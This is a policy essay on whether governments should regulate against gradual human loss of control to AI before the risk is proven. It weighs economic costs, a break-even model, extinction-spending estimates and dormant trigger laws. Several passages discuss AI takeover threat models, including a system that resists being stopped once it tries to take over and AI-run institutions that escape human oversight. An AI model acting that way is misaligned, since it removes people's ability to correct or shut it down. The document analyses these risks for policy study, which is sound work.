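Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that protect their people's influence may fall behind those that do not. How serious this is depends on how much the rules slow growth. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the cautious one grows by 2.5% a year while the other grows by 3%. After 30 years, the cautious country's economy is 14% smaller than the other's, which is unpleasant but survivable. If AI lets the other country grow by 10% a year while rules hold the cautious one to 5%, the cautious country's economy is a quarter the size of the other's after the same 30 years.

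The GDPR evidence is closer to the first case, because an increase in production costs of at most 0.6% happens once rather than every year. Lost innovation could reduce growth for longer, but economists have not established by how much. The second case requires AI that can do most human work, and such AI would also make any gradual loss of control permanent. The pressure to abandon the rules would therefore be greatest when they were most needed.

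Domestic rules put some firms at a greater disadvantage to foreign competitors than others. If Colorado makes lenders review their decisions, a foreign bank that lends in Colorado has to follow the same rule. But a manufacturer that exports its products may have to compete with rivals in countries without such rules. Large markets can also lead other countries to adopt their standards. By early 2022, 157 countries had privacy laws, according to Demirer and colleagues, and many had followed Europe's example. But privacy laws don't require a government to accept a weaker army, as strict AI rules might, so their spread is limited evidence that strict AI rules would spread too.

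Competition between countries also doesn't favor frontier-only regulation. A country that made its leading developers wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one could lose some of its lead in the technology that rival governments care about most. Requiring its banks to keep some loan officers would reduce that lead far less.

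## Should governments act before a slow risk is proven?

Nobody has shown that a whole society is losing control to AI, and rules that might prevent this would cost firms money from the day they took effect. A government could regulate now, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. If control were lost suddenly, the conclusive evidence might be the disaster itself. A gradual loss would leave more time to respond, but people disagree about whether anyone could use that time.

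### The case for waiting

Davidson contrasts gradual and sudden loss of control in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. By the time an AI system is obviously trying to take over, it may be too late to stop it, and the system will resist. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, has warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. If he is right, governments cannot wait for proof of the sudden danger before they act.

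If people lost control slowly, they could study the problem as it developed, so Davidson expects their response to be much better than any they could design today. They could also get help from more powerful AI, unless it was badly misaligned. And if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. Davidson was mainly arguing that researchers should leave this work for later, but his reasoning also applies to legislators. He separately doubts whether the theory is right.

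Early rules have often missed their target. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They add that regulation is hard to change once a government has committed to it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for restraint in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, because firms have to build products and change how they work before a new ability has much effect. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk may be zero and that research could help to settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan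 and Kapoor want governments to put much more effort into finding out whether such risks are real.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual way of weighing such risks, which is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Insurers can do this for car accidents because they have millions on record. Nobody has comparable records for AI, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government loses legitimacy when it restricts people's freedom on the basis of such guesses, because reasonable people can reject them.

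Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm wherever it comes from. Governments could protect the free press, hire technical experts, require companies to report accidents and build early warning systems. These steps would help whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous. Openly available models are a harder case, because they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies but would also make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor would promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who expects a sudden disaster soon would find that hard to accept.

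The follow-up essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* expresses the most concern about measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden people not directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

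By this standard, a law requiring banks to keep real reviewers would be less drastic than an emergency order blocking a model's release. The law would be precautionary, but it would bind the firms whose own choices caused the harm, and a legislature would pass it in the ordinary way. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to focus more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it. They do not expect gradual harms such as inequality and concentrated power to threaten humanity's existence, but they consider these harms extremely serious. So their position is a better argument against drastic controls on developers than against moderate rules for deployers.

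They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience. They recommend building it while waiting for proof of a risk, so a government that only waits is not fully following their advice.

### Why proof may arrive too late

Davidson's argument requires people to notice the loss and still be able to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt both. Rapid growth could hide the shift in economic power. A state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, so citizens would see little reason to object. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. An oversight board might need other AI systems to understand what the government's systems had done.

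*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about armed forces, where human control could shrink in steps too subtle to notice until people have given up their authority. The paper suggests following the same organisations for years to catch the trend earlier.

The people with the strongest reason to act may be the least able to. A worker whose labour nobody needs has a strong reason to want change but can no longer press for it by striking. The owners of AI companies could still change things, but they would have little reason to because they would be doing well for a long time.

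*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long a society would have before its institutions' loss of abilities becomes irreversible. The estimate is 15 to 20 years with middling assumptions about how fast those abilities erode, 8 to 12 years with faster erosion, and 40 to 50 with slower erosion. The paper presents the point of no return in every case as support for its model. But every case assumes some erosion, so the result depends largely on the model's assumptions and is weak evidence about real societies.

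The range of dates still helps in judging delay. More than six years will have passed between the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment and the planned start of the AI Act's main high-risk duties in December 2027. A government with 40 years to act would have time for such a delay, but one with 8 to 12 years would use up at least half of them before its rules began.

Lost skills could also make a late response harder. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a society that has handed a skill over to AI completely regains it far more slowly than it lost it, and policy alone cannot bring it back. The paper compares this to *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside insects and has lost about 87% of its ancestral genes over more than 200 million years. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a bank, unlike a bacterium, could recover what it lost by relearning lending from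 its records and retired staff. But that might take years, and the bank would need those skills as soon as the trouble became clear.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, wrote in 1980 that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this passage to AI.

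Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution from millions of them. By the time the harm was obvious, many other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

Gradual loss of control would be harder to address than air pollution from cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists what a government needs to control a risk, including technical skill, legal authority and political support. Drivers who breathed polluted air could still vote for cleaner engines. In the theory of gradual disempowerment, AI weakens voters' influence, so a late response may lack political support.

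Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed. Since nobody can predict the effects of a new technology, he advised making decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to undo. For a bank, this might mean handing lending over to AI one branch at a time while keeping experienced loan officers at the others.

Croy objects that this flexibility costs money. A bank cannot decide how many spare loan officers to keep without some idea of how likely and how serious a failure would be. He also thinks people are rarely as ignorant as Collingridge supposed. Someone assessing electric cars in 1990 could not foresee everything, but knew far more about cars than anyone did in 1908. Governments are in a similar position with AI, since they can already study pricing software, hiring and human review.

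Waiting also has consequences. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) compares it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. But a government can be right to act early and still regulate the wrong thing. According to the same article, officials in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

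### A break-even calculation

In a simple model, the choice between acting now and waiting for proof depends on five quantities. Let p be the chance that the drift towards gradual loss of control is real, and q the chance that waiting would make it too late to correct. Let L be the size of the loss, e the share of that loss that rules would prevent, and C the cost of the rules.

A government that acts now pays C whatever happens. One that waits pays C only if the drift turns out to be real and there is still time, which has a probability of p × (1 − q). Waiting therefore saves C with a probability of 1 − p × (1 − q). But if the drift is real and the government has waited too long, it loses the benefit of the rules, e × L. Acting early is better when

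p × q × e × L > C × (1 − p × (1 − q))

If p is 0.1, q is 0.3 and e is 0.2, the loss must be more than about 155 times the cost of the rules. Nobody has measured p, q or e, so these values are only illustrations.

| Case | p | q | e | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 155 × C |
| Drift half as likely | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 322 × C |
| Waiting half as dangerous | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 305 × C |
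| Rules half as effective | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 310 × C |
| Rules a tenth as effective | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1,550 × C |
| No second chance | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 50 × C |

The effectiveness of the rules matters about as much as the probability of the danger. Someone who gives the drift a 50% chance but expects rules to prevent only 2% of the loss would need the loss to be about 217 times the cost of the rules to justify acting. The case for acting is then weaker than at the starting point, even though the drift is five times as likely. An effectiveness (e) of 0.02 is not absurdly low for a rule that only requires human review, given how poorly reviewers have done in experiments.

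A rule that is cheap because it requires little still has this problem. A paperwork requirement that costs a tenth as much as real review and is a tenth as effective has the same break-even point.

The last row is closest to sudden loss of control, where a government that waits may get no second chance. In that case, with the same probability and effectiveness, early action is worthwhile for a loss about a third as large. Rules for a few developers would also probably cost much less than rules for the whole economy.

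The model leaves out Davidson's main point that later rules might be better. If waiting let the government write rules that prevent 40% of the loss instead of 20%, and there were a 70% chance of still being in time, waiting would prevent 28% of the loss on average if the drift is real. That is more than the 20% from acting early, so waiting would be the better choice however large the loss is. But this assumes that a government that acts early can't revise its rules. If it can replace weak rules with better ones as it learns, it gets both early protection and the benefit of better rules later. The case for early rules therefore depends a good deal on how easy they are to revise.

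Narayanan and Kapoor would object that p, q and e are all guesses. Although the model can't determine what a government should do, two people who disagree can use it to work out whether they differ over the danger, the time available or the rules.

### What it is worth paying to prevent extinction

The economist Charles Jones uses similar reasoning in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) to estimate how much the United States should spend on preventing AI from killing everyone. He starts from the value of $10 million per life that American agencies typically use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

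His main example assumes a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations, but zero in a third. One per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

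Spending is worthwhile only if ξ × T × W is more than about 1, where ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is the amount people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main example, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%.

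*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even if the risk is at the bottom of the range that AI experts give. However, the paper assumes that the money buys complete safety, so its estimate is a ceiling on what protection is worth and is little help in valuing measures that might not work.

Both estimates concern extinction, and Jones models it as a single event, which is closer to sudden loss of control. The estimates support spending much more on safety, but they don't necessarily support rules for banks. Jones also mentions work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. That finding is relevant to both sudden and gradual loss of control.

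His value of life, ten million dollars, is about 118 times American GDP per person, which gives a scale for the break-even calculation. Suppose economy-wide rules cost 0.5% of GDP a year for ten years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. That annual rate is similar to the higher estimates of what the GDPR added to firms' production costs. If the rules prevented 20% of the loss, the loss would have to equal about eight years' GDP for early action to break even, or about a fifteenth of the value of everyone's life. If they prevented 2%, it would have to equal about 78 years' GDP, or two-thirds of that value. Many people might put a permanent loss of influence at a fifteenth of the value of their lives, but far fewer would put it at two-thirds if they expected to stay rich and safe.

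### Cheap steps that buy time

Winter and Bullock propose a course between regulating and waiting, which they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy rules for now but build the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well later. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so they think a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

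Their first priority is getting information to governments. They want companies to report on their models, and employees to be able to warn officials about serious dangers without losing their jobs. They say a reporting rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

They have the most advanced AI in mind. Reports from deployers would involve far more organisations, though a statistical agency could limit the cost by surveying a sample of firms on how they use AI and how often staff overrule it.

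The break-even model shows how much such preparation could be worth. Suppose better information and trained officials reduced the chance that waiting would make correction impossible from 0.3 to 0.1. The smallest loss that would justify full rules now would then rise from 155 to 455 times the cost of those rules. If the loss were 155 times that cost, the preparation would be worth up to 60% of it. Cheap early steps can therefore make it more reasonable to postpone expensive ones, as long as the government is prepared to act on what it learns.

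*The enrichment paradox* suggests "fire drills", in which people regularly work without AI. In its model, even a modest amount of compulsory practice preserves a large share of a skill. The drills could also provide a warning. Many complex systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, so regulators would have reason to worry if a bank's staff took longer each year to resume normal lending without the agent. Researchers have not yet shown that this signal works for human skills.

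### Powers that stay dormant

A legislature can also pass a rule that takes effect only if something specific happens. Winter and Bullock recommend such "if-then" rules for AI. For instance, a law could require large banks to have staff decide a random 5% of loan applications without AI, but only if inspectors found two years in a row that reviewers had missed most of the bad decisions planted among their cases. Given the experiments on human review, banks might well meet that condition at once.

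For sudden loss of control, governments could base the decision to act on a model's abilities. Kornbluh describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly under which government experts would define hazard levels for AI, including for loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would have six months to publish them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want a law requiring the biggest companies to always be able to shut down their strongest models. To use such powers, officials would have to be able to act within hours.

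Rules against gradual loss of control should have a trigger that doesn't depend on an official's decision, because by the time people have lost influence, officials may depend on AI companies for tax revenue or advice. Kornbluh suggests default rules that apply automatically when an agency misses its deadline, as Congress wrote into hazardous-waste law. Acting early also helps because opponents of an existing law must win a vote to repeal it, while they may be able to block a new one just by delaying it.

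But legislatures do weaken laws before they take effect. The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, and Colorado replaced its first AI act before the main requirements applied. A dormant law is especially easy to weaken because no reviewer's job depends on it and no customer has benefited from it yet.

The trigger can also go out of date. Winter and Bullock cite the $100 million minimum training cost in California's vetoed SB 1047. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its leading reasoning system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, although they accept that this gives unelected officials more power. An agency under pressure from industry could also keep raising the trigger so that no firm ever reached it.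 A legislature could guard against that by letting the agency lower the trigger on its own but requiring a vote to raise it.
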